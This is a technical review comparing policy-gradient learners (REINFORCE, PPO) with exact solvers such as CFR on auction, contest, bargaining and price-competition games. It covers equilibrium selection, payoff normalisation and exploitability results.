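In the price competition, the follower sees the leader's price before setting its own. Each firm has a private cost c between 0 and 1. The firm with the lower price p sells 10 − p units and earns (p − c)(10 − p).

Because the follower matches any price above its own cost, the leader makes the sale only when the follower's cost is higher than the leader's price. The leader therefore maximises

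(p − c)(10 − p)(1 − F(p)),

where F(p) = p/2 + p²/2 is the probability that the follower's cost is below p. A leader with zero cost charges about 0.54 and makes the sale 59% of the time. Moving second is an advantage. The follower expects 2.27 in equilibrium and the leader 0.79.

Each firm has its own network, so this game tests independent learners against a known equilibrium.

| Firm | Measure | REINFORCE | PPO |
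|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | strategy distance | 0.0064 | 0.0053 |
| Leader | loss against equilibrium follower | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Follower | strategy distance | 0.0046 | 0.0059 |
| Follower | loss against equilibrium leader | 0.0337 | 0.0435 |

REINFORCE learns a better follower strategy than PPO here, and its advantage in distance is more than three times the standard error. PPO therefore doesn't always perform better, even when the solution is known.

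The follower's loss is much larger than the leader's, although both firms' prices are about equally accurate. When the follower tries to match the leader's price, it loses the whole sale if it goes slightly above and gives up money on every unit if it goes slightly below. With a cost of 0.4 and a leader's price of 0.75, undercutting by 0.005 costs the follower about 0.044. Small errors reduce its payoff in proportion to their size, whereas in the running example the loss grows only with the square of the error.

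### Information about a common value

In the standard games, a player's private information reveals nothing about its rivals' information. Pieroth and colleagues replace this assumption with two models in which the players share one unknown value, or one unknown cost in price competition. The mineral-rights model resembles bidding for an oil field. The common value is uniform between 0 and 1, and each player sees a number drawn uniformly between 0 and twice that value. In the affiliated model, each player's observation combines a part common to all players with a part specific to that player, and the common value is the average of the observations.

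Players in both models have to avoid the winner's curse. In the mineral-rights model, an observation of 0.8 implies an expected value of about 0.65. If the player also learns that its two rivals saw lower numbers, the expected value falls to about 0.57. A bidder who wins because it had the highest observation will have paid too much unless its bid allowed for this drop.

In a sequential auction, a bidder who loses the first object can infer that the winner probably saw a higher signal of its value, so the object is probably worth more than the losing bidder thought. In the second-price version with mineral-rights information and strong risk aversion, the learned bids rise steeply from the first round to the second. Pieroth and colleagues attribute the rise to this good news about the value and to the second round being the last chance to win.

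The table shows the verifier's estimates, with standard deviations across ten runs. The sequential auctions also have risk-averse bidders, with risk aversion set to the middle of the three levels tested.

| Game and information | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price sale, mineral rights | 0.0015 ± 0.0012 | 0.0019 ± 0.0012 |
| First-price sale, affiliated | 0.0003 ± 0.0001 | −0.0001 ± 0.0000 |
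| Contest, affiliated, observations revealed | 0.0330 ± 0.0020 | 0.0167 ± 0.0012 |
| Contest, affiliated, bids revealed | 0.0039 ± 0.0017 | 0.0074 ± 0.0014 |
| Price leader, mineral rights | 0.0017 ± 0.0029 | 0.0072 ± 0.0064 |
| Price leader, affiliated | 0.0056 ± 0.0046 | 0.0189 ± 0.0399 |

The two affiliated contests give the clearest evidence that the ranking depends on the game. PPO's loss is half of REINFORCE's when finalists see each other's observations, but almost twice REINFORCE's when they see each other's bids. Both differences are far too big to be chance variation between runs. Pieroth and colleagues don't explain the reversal. They call the losses small, but they don't give the players' expected payoffs, so it is hard to say how serious a loss of 0.033 is.

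REINFORCE's lead over PPO is less certain for the price leader with affiliated costs. The standard deviation of PPO's loss there is twice the mean, so a few bad runs may account for most of the average. Different runs also settled on different price levels.

The leader's small losses in these two games are also weaker evidence of equilibrium than their size suggests. According to Pieroth and colleagues, the follower takes nearly all the profit and the leader earns less than 0.001. If the verifier's estimates are right, a PPO leader could earn many times more by changing its prices, although the amounts are small compared with the follower's earnings. As in the standard price competition, the estimates for the follower are negative, between −0.04 and −0.09, so they don't rule out a real loss.

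### Unequal contestants

In another variant of the contest, a weak player with a value between 1 and 1.5 faces a strong player with a value between 1 and 2. Weak players with low values learn to bid zero in the first round, because they would probably lose and still have to pay. Weak players with high values bid more than a strong player with the same value would. All ten runs produced approximately the same strategies.

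REINFORCE has lower estimated losses than PPO for all four players (0.0026 to 0.0064, compared with 0.0040 to 0.0081). This is weak evidence that REINFORCE is the better algorithm for the game, because each difference is only about one standard error and the four players' results come from the same runs. Pieroth and colleagues also adjusted REINFORCE's learning rate and initial spread for this variant, but left PPO on the default settings.

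The losses may not be negligible either. In the standard contest, a loss of 0.008 would be about a fifth of a player's expected payoff. The share is probably lower for strong players, who can expect to earn more.

In the second-price sale of two objects, Pieroth and colleagues also gave each of three otherwise identical bidders its own network. The bidders reached an asymmetric equilibrium, with estimated losses below 0.001 under both algorithms.

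### Risk aversion

To model risk aversion, Pieroth and colleagues convert each payoff x into a utility of

(1 − e^(−ρx))/ρ,

where a higher ρ means stronger risk aversion. With ρ = 2, a payoff of 0.4 has a utility of 0.28, and a payoff of 0.8 has a utility of 0.40. A player would therefore much rather have 0.4 for certain than an even chance of 0.8 or nothing.

In the contest, the estimated losses lie between −0.0020 and 0.0018 for both algorithms at all three levels of risk aversion. More risk-averse players bid less in the first round, which agrees with earlier theory and laboratory experiments by Stracke and colleagues, where players hold back because they might not win the only prize. The simulated players face less of this risk because, as Pieroth and colleagues describe the payoffs, the simulator averages over who wins the final before applying the utility formula. The players are therefore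 averse to the risk of losing in the first round but not to the final's random draw.

In price competition, risk aversion lowers the leader's prices. A lower price earns less per sale but makes a sale more likely, just as a higher bid does in a first-price auction. Pieroth and colleagues contrast this with Wambach's prediction that risk aversion keeps prices high. But Wambach's firms set prices simultaneously and are uncertain about costs, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

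### Payoffs of minus 100 trillion

The same formula caused a numerical problem because it limits the utility of a gain to 1/ρ but makes the disutility of a loss grow exponentially. Before training, the networks set poor prices that sometimes lead to large losses. With ρ = 2, Pieroth and colleagues report initial utilities of around −10¹⁴, which corresponds to a loss of about 16.5.

| Payoff | Utility, ρ = 0.5 | Utility, ρ = 1 | Utility, ρ = 2 |
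|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| −16.5 | −7,650 | −15 million | −10¹⁴ |

With payoffs this large, a few disastrous sales can outweigh everything else in a batch. They also dominate the training of PPO's value network, because squaring the prediction errors gives the largest ones even more weight. Rounding may even erase ordinary profits. Single-precision numbers, which neural networks commonly use, are about 8 million apart near 10¹⁴, so adding a utility of 0.49 to a number that size changes nothing.

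Pieroth and colleagues therefore normalised PPO's payoffs at ρ = 2. Their REINFORCE code already normalised payoffs in every game. With this change, PPO's estimated losses were 0.0001 for the leader and −0.0014 for the follower. REINFORCE's were 0.0000 and 0.0052.

In nearly all the games, REINFORCE used normalised payoffs and PPO used unnormalised ones, so the results compare two particular implementations rather than the algorithms in general. If the normalisation also subtracts the average payoff, it gives REINFORCE a simple baseline.

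### How far the comparison reaches

The games have at most five players and four stages, and every decision is a single number. They therefore don't test the setting where the 2023 comparison found REINFORCE weakest, in which bidders had to choose eight bids at once. The verifier also could not easily check such a case. With 64 possible bids for each of eight items, it would have to try about 280 trillion combinations for every draw in a single stage.

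Real multi-round auctions can be larger still. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies auctions in which bidders compete for packages of items over several rounds, and says that traditional equilibrium solvers cannot handle the full games. It presents learning as a compromise that takes less computation than solving for an equilibrium but allows more strategic behaviour than simulating bidders with fixed rules.

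Pieroth and colleagues tuned the learning rates and initial spreads for individual settings. They don't report how the results change with other values, so these tables don't show how much tuning a new game would need. Comparing the algorithms with the same tuning effort and the same treatment of payoffs would show whether the reversals in the contest and the price competition come from the algorithms or from their settings.

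## Which equilibrium separate learners reach when there are several

A small utility loss shows that bidders are close to some equilibrium, but a game can have several, with very different payoffs. For example, the two-bidder second-price auction has a truthful equilibrium and a lopsided one, in which one bidder always bids 1, its rival always bids 0, and the high bidder gets the object for free. The high bidder's expected payoff is then 1/2 instead of 1/6, and its rival and the seller get nothing.

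Policy-gradient learners would have trouble leaving the lopsided equilibrium. If the two bidders' bids scatter around 1 and 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same bidder wins practically every auction, at a price it can't influence. Small changes to either bidder's bid don't affect its own payoff, so both gradients are effectively zero.

### Two high bidders and one low bidder

The clearest experimental case is the second-price sale of two objects to three bidders who each want one. In the symmetric equilibrium, every bidder bids half its value for the first object and its full value for the second. Pieroth and colleagues gave each bidder its own network, and both REINFORCE and PPO consistently reached an asymmetric set of strategies. For the first object, two bidders bid more than in the symmetric equilibrium and the third bid less. All three bid their full values for the second object.

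| Networks | Learned strategies | Loss, REINFORCE | Loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| one shared | symmetric | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| one per bidder | asymmetric | 0.0008 to 0.0009 | 0.0005 to 0.0007 |

The estimated payoffs are also nearly the same. The low bidder earns 0.2476 and the high bidders 0.2466 each, compared with 0.2465 in the shared-network run and 0.25 in the exact symmetric equilibrium. A researcher who looked only at losses and payoffs would not notice that the bidders were playing differently.

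Pieroth and colleagues found no earlier report of such an equilibrium. According to *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (2013), Weber and Milgrom showed that auctions of this kind have a unique symmetric equilibrium, but that result does not rule out asymmetric ones.

The learned bid functions appear only as a plot, but one can calculate an exact equilibrium of the same shape. If the third bidder bids zero for the first object, whichever of the other two loses it faces the third bidder in the second stage. A bidder with value v expects a payoff of v²/2 from that stage, so it should be willing to pay up to v − v²/2 for the first object. At v = 0.8 this is 0.48, compared with 0.40 in the symmetric equilibrium.

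The third bidder has no reason to raise its bid. If the higher of its rivals' values is m, winning the first object would cost m − m²/2. If the bidder waits, the remaining rival's value is uniform between 0 and m, so outbidding that rival costs m/2 on average, which is never more than m − m²/2.

The sale also has a lopsided equilibrium like the one in the single auction. In all three equilibria below, everyone bids their value for the second object.

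| Equilibrium | Bids for the first object | Expected payoffs | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | v/2 from everyone | 0.25 each | 0.50 |
| Two high, one low | v − v²/2 from two bidders, 0 from the third | 0.25 each | 0.50 |
| One aggressive bidder | 1 from one bidder, 0 from the others | 0.50, 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.33 |

In the first two equilibria, the objects always go to the two bidders with the highest values, so revenue equivalence makes the expected payoffs identical. This explains why the learned payoffs were so similar. Pieroth and colleagues also write that the low bidder wins less often but earns more when it wins. In the calculated equilibrium, that would not be true of the whole sale, because every bidder wins an object two-thirds of the time. They may mean only the first object, or the learned bids may differ from the calculated ones.

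### Why separate networks drift apart

Pieroth and colleagues don't explain why separate learners leave the symmetric equilibrium, but a calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the rivals play the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder has value 0.8, and the highest rival bid is 0.3, from a rival with value 0.6. If the bidder wins the first object, it pays 0.3. If it waits for the second, it also pays 0.3 on average, because the remaining rival's value is uniform between 0 and 0.6. Waiting leaves the expected payment unchanged at every price below 0.4, so the bidder loses nothing by bidding less than half its value.

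Small errors can therefore determine where the bidders go. Suppose bidder i bids v/2 + eᵢ for the first object, where the errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ are small. Bidder 1's bid matters only when it is about to overtake its highest rival. If that rival is bidder 2, the alternatives are:

- Winning now earns v/2 − e₁.
- Waiting leaves bidder 3, whose value is below about v + 2(e₁ − e₃). The second object then costs half that on average, so waiting earns about v/2 − e₁ + e₃.

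The difference is −e₃. By the same argument it is −e₂ if the highest rival is bidder 3. Multiplying by the density of such close contests, which is 2v for each rival, gives bidder 1's payoff gradient:

−2v(e₂ + e₃).

When all bidders share one bid function, they have the same error e, and the gradient of −4ve moves their bids back to equilibrium. Separate bidders can have different errors, such as 0.01, 0.01 and −0.02. The first two bidders then have a gradient of +0.02v and raise their bids further, while the third has a gradient of −0.04v and lowers its bid further. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore a saddle point, because gradient steps shrink an error that all bidders share but widen differences between them.

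This calculation assumes exact gradients, equal learning rates and a separate update at every value. It fits the experiment but doesn't prove that REINFORCE or PPO networks must behave this way. A direct test would be to copy the trained shared network into three separate networks, continue training them, and see whether they diverge.

The same indifference may also explain why the shared network has the larger estimated loss. Suppose it bids 0.007 too much for the first object, which is about the size of the strategy distances in those runs. A bidder that drops its first bid to zero then saves 0.007 in the one-third of sales where it would have won the first object, an average gain of about 0.0023. The loss against rivals who play the exact equilibrium, which was only about 0.0001, doesn't include this gain.

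### First-price bidders stay symmetric

With first-price rules, bidders with separate networks all ended up near the symmetric equilibrium. Separate networks therefore allow asymmetric outcomes but don't always produce them. Pieroth and colleagues cite a result by Chawla and Hartline that a single-stage first-price auction with symmetric bidders has no asymmetric equilibrium, but they cite no such result for two stages.

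The difference may arise because a first-price bidder has to change two bids at once. Suppose its rivals play the symmetric equilibrium, and a bidder with value 0.8 bids zero for the first object. In the second-price sale, it still earns its full equilibrium payoff of 0.469 if it keeps bidding its value for the second object. In the first-price sale, it can also earn 0.469, but only by adjusting its second bid to the first price. For example, after losing to a bid of 0.2, it can infer that the remaining rival's value is below 0.6 and that this rival will bid at most 0.3, so it should bid 0.3 instead of its usual 0.4. If it always bids 0.4, its payoff falls to 0.384. A learner that changes only its first bid therefore has a reason to change it back. No experiment has tested this explanation.

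### Prices that depend on the random seed

Repeated runs produce consistent results in the second-price sale but not in the price competition with affiliated costs. In the price competition, the leader's learned prices have a similar shape in every run, but their level varies with the random seed, typically between 2.2 and 3.7. Pieroth and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several equilibria with very small utility losses.

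The follower ignores its own cost signal and sets a price slightly below the leader's, so the leader sells almost nothing. The leader's payoff therefore hardly depends on its price, and the gradient barely moves that price up or down. The leader's price matters much more to the follower and to customers, as an example with a cost of 1 per unit shows.

| Price | Units sold | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
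| 2.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 3.7 | 6.3 | 17.0 |

A researcher who trained the firms only once could therefore mistake an arbitrary price level for a prediction. With mineral-rights costs, prices settled close to 1, and Pieroth and colleagues do not mention any such variation.

Having several equilibria doesn't always affect outcomes. Standard price competition has infinitely many equilibria, because a follower whose cost is above the leader's price can set any higher price. These equilibria differ only in prices at which the follower sells nothing.

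In the elimination contest with weak and strong players, repeated runs gave consistent results, and players of the same type learned nearly identical strategies although each had its own network. Pieroth and colleagues point out that asymmetric games often have several equilibria, so the learners could have settled on different strategies. But the consistent results don't show that the contest has only one equilibrium, since all the runs used similar starting conditions.

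### What has been tested

The evidence is strongest for the effect of sharing a network. Pieroth and colleagues used the same learning rate and initial spread of bids in all their sequential auctions, so the setups in the second-price comparison differ in little besides the number of networks.

| Possible cause | Evidence from these games |
|---|---|
| Shared or separate networks | Changes the outcome in the second-price sale but not in the first-price sale |
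| Random seed | Changes the price level with affiliated costs; runs agree in the unequal contest |
| Initial bid functions | No separate test |
| Learning rates | No test of their effect on selection |
| Exploration noise | No test of its effect on selection |

Changing the seed normally changes both the networks' initial weights and the random draws during training, so the variation in price levels doesn't show which of the two matters. A researcher could separate their effects by repeating training from the same initial weights with different draws, and then from different initial weights with the same draws.

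The calculation for the second-price sale suggests that initial bids matter. Near the symmetric equilibrium, a bidder that starts below the others has an incentive to bid even lower, so it is likely to become the low bidder. Unequal learning rates could also favour one bidder, because the fastest learner moves away from the symmetric equilibrium first.

Exploration noise may matter most in the lopsided single auction. If it scattered the bids widely enough to overlap, the aggressive bidder would sometimes pay more than its value, and its rival would sometimes win at a profit. Both would then have a reason to bid closer to their values. None of the experiments here tested these predictions.

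Running more seeds is an easy way to look for more equilibria, and Pieroth and colleagues suggest using learning to find a variety of them. In the second-price sale, however, more runs with separate networks would probably keep finding the asymmetric equilibrium. A researcher would also have to train a shared network to find the symmetric one.

### Asymmetric auctions and bargaining

Two studies by Bichler, Kohring and co-authors, reprinted in Kohring's thesis, extend equilibrium learning to asymmetric auctions and bargaining. They use NPGA, and for bargaining they also use a method that discretises the game, so they are only indirect evidence about REINFORCE and PPO. In the asymmetric auctions, separate networks closely approximated the equilibrium in every model with a known solution. This shows that separate learners can reach known equilibria, but not which one they reach when there are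 several.

Bargaining is a harder test of selection. Even with uniform values and costs, the sealed-bid game with trade at the midpoint has infinitely many equilibria. Equal prices also lead to a trade, which allows a simple family of equilibria in which the buyer and seller settle on a price a between 0 and 1:

- The buyer bids a if its value is at least a, and otherwise bids zero.
- The seller asks a if its cost is at most a, and otherwise asks 1.

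Neither side can gain by naming another price. If the buyer bids less than a, the trade fails, and if it bids more, it pays more without trading more often. The same reasoning applies to the seller. Any a gives an equilibrium, but a determines both the expected total gain, a(1 − a)/2, and the fraction of it that the buyer gets, 1 − a.

| Equilibrium | Total gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
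| Single price, a = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Single price, a = 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| Straight-line strategies | 0.141 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

No equilibrium has a higher expected total gain than the straight-line one. In another family of equilibria, where the buyer's and seller's strategies mirror each other, the gain ranges from zero to that maximum. The bargaining study cites a theorem that certain step-function equilibria, including the single-price ones, are robust to small perturbations, and suggests that local search methods are therefore likely to be attracted to them. A proof that learners restricted to straight-line strategies converge locally to the straight-line equilibrium thus doesn't establish which equilibrium neural networks would reach, since neural networks can also approximate step functions.

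### Selection through exploration

Theorists have studied equilibrium selection more directly for other kinds of learners. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) notes that earlier results mostly concern rules that select efficient equilibria under strong assumptions, and that little is known about how an algorithm's design affects selection. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) prove that an algorithm's exploration rule can determine which equilibrium the learners reach.

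In their model, each player has a belief about how its opponents play and responds almost optimally to it. After a long period of play, the player may test the belief against what it observed, and it draws a new one at random if the test fails. Even if the belief passes, the player replaces it with probability

ξ^f(V),

where V is the payoff the player expects, f is a positive increasing function and ξ is a small number between 0 and 1. Players with lower payoffs therefore explore more. With ξ = 0.0001 and f(V) = V, a player that expects 0.25 explores with probability 0.10, and one that expects 0.17 with probability about 0.21.

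As ξ goes to zero, the learners spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest value of f(V) among the players. If all players have the same f, these equilibria make the worst-off player as well off as possible, because that player explores most and is therefore the most likely to upset the current outcome. Giving one player a lower f makes it explore more and can shift the selection towards equilibria that favour it.

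Of the three equilibria of the second-price sale, this criterion would reject the one with a single aggressive bidder, where the lowest payoff is 0.17 instead of 0.25. It would not choose between the other two, because each bidder's payoff is the same in both. The theorem requires finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't cover this sale. It also relies on players who occasionally discard their whole strategy. REINFORCE and PPO bidders instead explore by randomly varying their bids around their current strategy, and neither method makes bidders explore more when their payoffs are low.

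## Comparisons with exact solvers on small auctions

When an auction has only a few possible values and bids, a computer can solve it almost exactly and measure exactly how exploitable any learned strategy is. In tests on small takeover auctions, PPO got closer to equilibrium than most other methods that train neural networks. The best solvers that store the whole strategy in a table usually got even closer, in less time.

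### Exact best responses in a finite auction

Suppose an auction has two bidders and an object with four possible values. Each bidder sees one of four signals and chooses one of five bids, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 1,600 combinations of value, signals and bids. To find a best response, a program calculates the expected payoff of each bid at each signal, which takes 20 sums of 80 terms, and picks the bid with the highest payoff at each signal. The utility loss is exact because there is no simulation noise and no gap between grid points.

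In finite auctions, bidders in equilibrium often have to randomise, unlike in the first-price auctions with continuous values, where the equilibrium bid at each value was deterministic. With only a few values, a rival could beat a predictable bid by going one step higher. A Gaussian would often be unable to represent the equilibrium, so the network returns a probability for each possible bid instead of a mean and a spread. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives the example of a strategy that mixes equally between −1 and 1. In three of the paper's four sequential games, PPO with a single Gaussian could not come close to equilibrium for this reason.

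### Rivals to policy gradients

Researchers have four main alternatives for games with private information:

- Fictitious play repeatedly computes each player's best response to the average of its rivals' past strategies.
- Double oracle finds an equilibrium among a small set of strategies, adds each player's best response to that equilibrium to the set, and repeats.
- Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) tracks how much more each action would have earned than the player's strategy did, in every situation the player can face, and favours the actions with the highest totals.
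- Mirror descent shifts probability towards better actions while penalising distance from the current strategy. A version called magnetic mirror descent also penalises distance from a reference strategy.

In two-player zero-sum games, fictitious play, double oracle and CFR provably approach a Nash equilibrium, although in fictitious play and CFR only the time-averaged strategies do so. Magnetic mirror descent with a fixed reference strategy converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players still choose inferior actions some of the time. *NashDreamer* (2026) points out that its exploitability therefore stays above zero. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) applies mirror descent and the closely related dual averaging to auctions.

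Games too large to store in a table need neural versions of these methods. The best known are neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), Deep CFR, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which extends double oracle.

### Seven thousand runs on board and dice games

Many researchers considered plain policy gradients unsuitable for imperfect-information games because the learners can cycle. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier studies had tuned these methods badly. Magnetic mirror descent was known to work well, and PPO is much like it. Both raise expected payoff, reward randomness and limit the size of each update.

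The experiments covered seven algorithms on five two-player zero-sum games: a version of liar's dice and four versions of noughts and crosses or Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, which are the situations a player can tell apart. The first round used 50 random settings per algorithm and game, with three seeds each. The second reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps.

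PPO, magnetic mirror descent and PPG (Phasic Policy Gradient, a variant of PPO that trains the value network partly in separate phases) had the lowest exploitability, with roughly equal results. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO succeeded only occasionally, and the neural version of CFR was never competitive.

Tuning mattered a great deal. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with an entropy bonus weighted between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. A high weight makes sense in games that require random play, but it would be less suitable for the continuous auctions in earlier sections, where the bonus keeps bids away from a deterministic equilibrium.

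Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of each rival approach, and all the algorithms seemed to still be improving when training stopped. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a later policy-gradient learner reached superhuman play in a strategy game, but beating strong opponents doesn't establish low exploitability.

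The study also compares neural methods mainly with one another. Tabular methods are far more accurate where they are feasible. After 512 iterations, a tabular version of CFR had an exploitability of 0.0004 in hidden noughts and crosses and 0.001 in one version of hidden Hex. Magnetic mirror descent with a neural network ended with an exploitability of about 0.14 and 0.20 in the same games.

### Nine solvers on takeover auctions

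Naboulsi tested whether these results carry over to auctions. In his main game, two companies submit sealed first-price bids for a common-value target, and each has only a noisy signal of the target's value.

On the smallest auction, REINFORCE with a table of bid probabilities instead of a network reached an exploitability of 0.0006, compared with 0.0025 for CFR and 0.015 for magnetic mirror descent. CFR's remaining error is due to when it was stopped, and more iterations would reduce it.

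On a larger auction with five values and six bids, each policy-gradient network trained on 300,000 simulated auctions, with five seeds.

| Method | Exploitability | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, tabular | 0.0037 | 69 |
| PSRO with exact best responses | 0.0048 | 44 |
| PPG | 0.013 ± 0.004 | about 300 |
| PPO | 0.016 ± 0.008 | about 300 |
| Deep CFR | 0.122 ± 0.007 | – |
| Generic deep policy gradient | 0.213 ± 0.029 | 141 |
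| NFSP | 0.496 ± 0.004 | 187 |

PPO's exploitability was 13 times lower than the generic policy gradient's, but clipping may not be the reason, because the generic method also used a different loss function and updated from 16 auctions at a time instead of 256. The training budget was also small, so a longer run might have brought PPO closer to CFR. Kohring and colleagues used 262,144 auctions for a single training step.

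Tabular REINFORCE lost its advantage in the other games. The next table comes from a separate comparison in which the neural methods had 150,000 auctions each. In the toehold version, one bidder already owns part of the target.

| Method | Small common-value | Larger common-value | With toehold | Private values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.0019 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 | 0.0019 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, tabular | 0.0112 | 0.0236 | 0.0222 | 0.0138 |
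| REINFORCE, tabular | 0.0008 | 0.0759 | 0.3187 | 0.0603 |
| PPO | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.014 |

REINFORCE's exploitability rose almost a hundredfold from the small common-value auction to the larger one. This may be partly because it trained on only 200 batches of 256 auctions, about a third of what PPO received. Naboulsi doesn't report how REINFORCE's results varied across seeds, so its narrow win over CFR on the smallest game could be luck.

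He concludes that the exact solvers (he includes magnetic mirror descent) beat the learners wherever a tabular solution is feasible. His figures support this for CFR and PSRO, but magnetic mirror descent roughly matched PPO in three of the four games and was ahead only in the toehold version.

### Larger auctions and more rounds

CFR goes through the whole game tree at every iteration, while PPO samples the same number of auctions per update however large the tree is. To see when this difference begins to favour PPO, Naboulsi measured how long each algorithm took to reduce exploitability to 0.05. Naboulsi ran PPO with three seeds and at most 600,000 auctions per run.

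| Values and bids | States in the tree | CFR, seconds | PPO, seconds | PPO runs that succeeded | PPO's best exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2,005 | 2 | 193 | 3 of 3 | 0.006 |
| 6 and 8 | 15,811 | 32 | 238 | 3 of 3 | 0.022 |
| 8 and 10 | 56,905 | 156 | 278 | 2 of 3 | 0.044 |
| 12 and 14 | 364,765 | 1,550 | – | 0 of 3 | 0.128 |

CFR's time grew nearly 800-fold while the tree grew about 180-fold. PPO's average time stayed almost constant, but that average excludes runs that never reached the target, and PPO's best result got steadily worse as the auctions grew. PPO kept the settings chosen for a small auction, so better tuning might help. PPO did not overtake CFR in any of the auctions tested.

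The ranking was different in an auction with several rounds. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied a takeover auction in which bidders take turns raising the price or withdrawing. With three rounds and about 6,655 states, PPG reached 0.0007 in 300,000 auctions, with similar results on all five seeds. CFR had reached 0.0069 when it stopped, and would have gone lower with more time. PPO averaged 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.029, the generic policy gradient levelled off near 0.37, and NFSP was still at 1.16. PPG and PPO had performed almost equally in the sealed-bid auctions, so PPG's extra training of the value network may matter more when early bids affect later rounds, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

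Neural methods are most clearly useful when a game is too large to solve with a table. A sealed-bid takeover auction with eight signals per bidder has about 6 × 10¹⁴ possible histories. Naboulsi trained best responses in this auction and found no profitable deviation from PPO's or PPG's strategies, but a gain of 0.071 against a simple bidder that ignored the winner's curse. These estimates of the gain from deviating are only lower bounds, so they can't establish how much closer to equilibrium the trained bidders are than the simple bidder.

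### Last iterates, averages and learning rates

The scores for PPO, PPG and the generic policy gradient do not describe the networks at the end of training. Learners in zero-sum games tend to circle the equilibrium, so Naboulsi averaged the probability of each bid at each signal over the second half of the run. On the auction with five values and six bids, over three seeds, PPO's strategies had these scores:

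| PPO strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Final network | 0.052 ± 0.026 |
| Average of bid probabilities | 0.021 ± 0.009 |
| Network with averaged weights | 0.026 ± 0.006 |

Keeping only the final network would therefore have given a strategy about two and a half times as exploitable as the average. Averaging the weights generally gives a different strategy from averaging the bids, but here it worked almost as well, perhaps because the networks from the second half of a single run were similar. Averaging the weights is useful in large auctions, where no one can list the bid probabilities at every combination of signals.

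Discarding the first half of training gave the policy-gradient methods an advantage over Deep CFR and NFSP, whose averages include the early strategies. This doesn't explain their lead, since PPG and PPO scored 0.011 and 0.022 when they also averaged over the whole run.

The learning rate had a larger effect. At a high rate, the final strategy of the generic policy gradient cycled, with exploitability near 0.40. A lower rate stopped the cycling, which fits the matching-pennies example, where smaller steps slowed the outward spiral.

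A stronger entropy bonus might also have helped. Naboulsi set the bonus's weight to 0.01, well below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues, although the right weight also depends on the size of the payoffs.

Newer methods pull the learner towards a running average of its own past during training, so that the final strategy is usable. *EMAgnet* (2026) does this with PPO and reports lower exploitability than its baselines in a four-card version of Goofspiel, where players bid cards for prizes. *GARIP* (2026) used a similar method in a small poker game and reached an exploitability of 0.074 after 3,000 iterations, compared with 0.116 for CFR. CFR had not converged by then, so this shows faster early progress rather than a better final result.

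### Payoffs recast as profit differences

CFR's guarantee covers the sealed-bid auctions only because Naboulsi scored each bidder on its profit minus its rival's, which changes the equilibrium.

Naboulsi's toehold results show how misleading this can be. Under the altered scoring, a bidder's average equilibrium bid rises from 2.03 without a toehold to 2.27 when it already owns 40% of the target. With ordinary profits, the bid stays flat to within 0.002 on a fine grid of bids. Naboulsi obtained the flat result by running fictitious play on the bidders' own profits, but did not train PPO on those payoffs, so his benchmark provides no direct evidence that PPO finds the equilibrium of the ordinary auction.

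Zero-sum scoring also hides the problem of equilibrium selection, because it gives a player the same payoff in every equilibrium. Naboulsi ran fictitious play from six starting points in the three-round auction with ordinary profits and no toehold. The first bidder earned about 0.184 in every run, but the rival gave up immediately after the opening bid a third of the time in four runs and almost never in the other two. The strategies he compared were equilibria to within about 0.000002, so even a nearly exact solver does not yield a single prediction of how the bidders behave.

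Another weakness of the comparison among neural methods is that Naboulsi searched for a good learning rate for the policy gradients but used recommended settings for Deep CFR and NFSP. This could exaggerate PPO's lead over them, though it can't explain why PPO trailed CFR. Rudolph and colleagues tried the same number of settings for each algorithm and found a similar ranking, which makes the lead more believable. Both takeover studies have the same sole author, who works at a consultancy. He has released the code, so others can repeat the experiments.

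### Clock auctions with two and three bidders

Greg d'Eon, Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared PPO with CFR on ordinary payoffs in *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They studied clock auctions, which governments use to sell radio spectrum. In each round, bidders state how many licences of each type they want at the current prices. Prices rise for any type where demand exceeds supply, and the auction ends when no such type remains.

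The version of CFR used in the comparison samples the other bidders' actions but tries every action of one bidder at each of that bidder's decisions, whereas PPO learns only from the actions it takes. CFR is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium outside two-player zero-sum games, so neither method was certain to find one here.

With two bidders, the games had at most about 700 information states. PPO was sensitive to its settings, and many of the 60 combinations that d'Eon and colleagues tried often ended far from equilibrium. The best combination always brought NashConv below 0.1. They then ran CFR and the tuned PPO 500 times each, for an hour per run. Of the 1,000 runs, 904 ended with a NashConv of exactly zero and 24 with more than 0.1. An exact zero was possible because the researchers replaced each learned strategy with its most likely action before scoring it. Bidders that asked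 for the most profitable bundle at current prices had a NashConv between 0.18 and 3.10 in the largest of these games.

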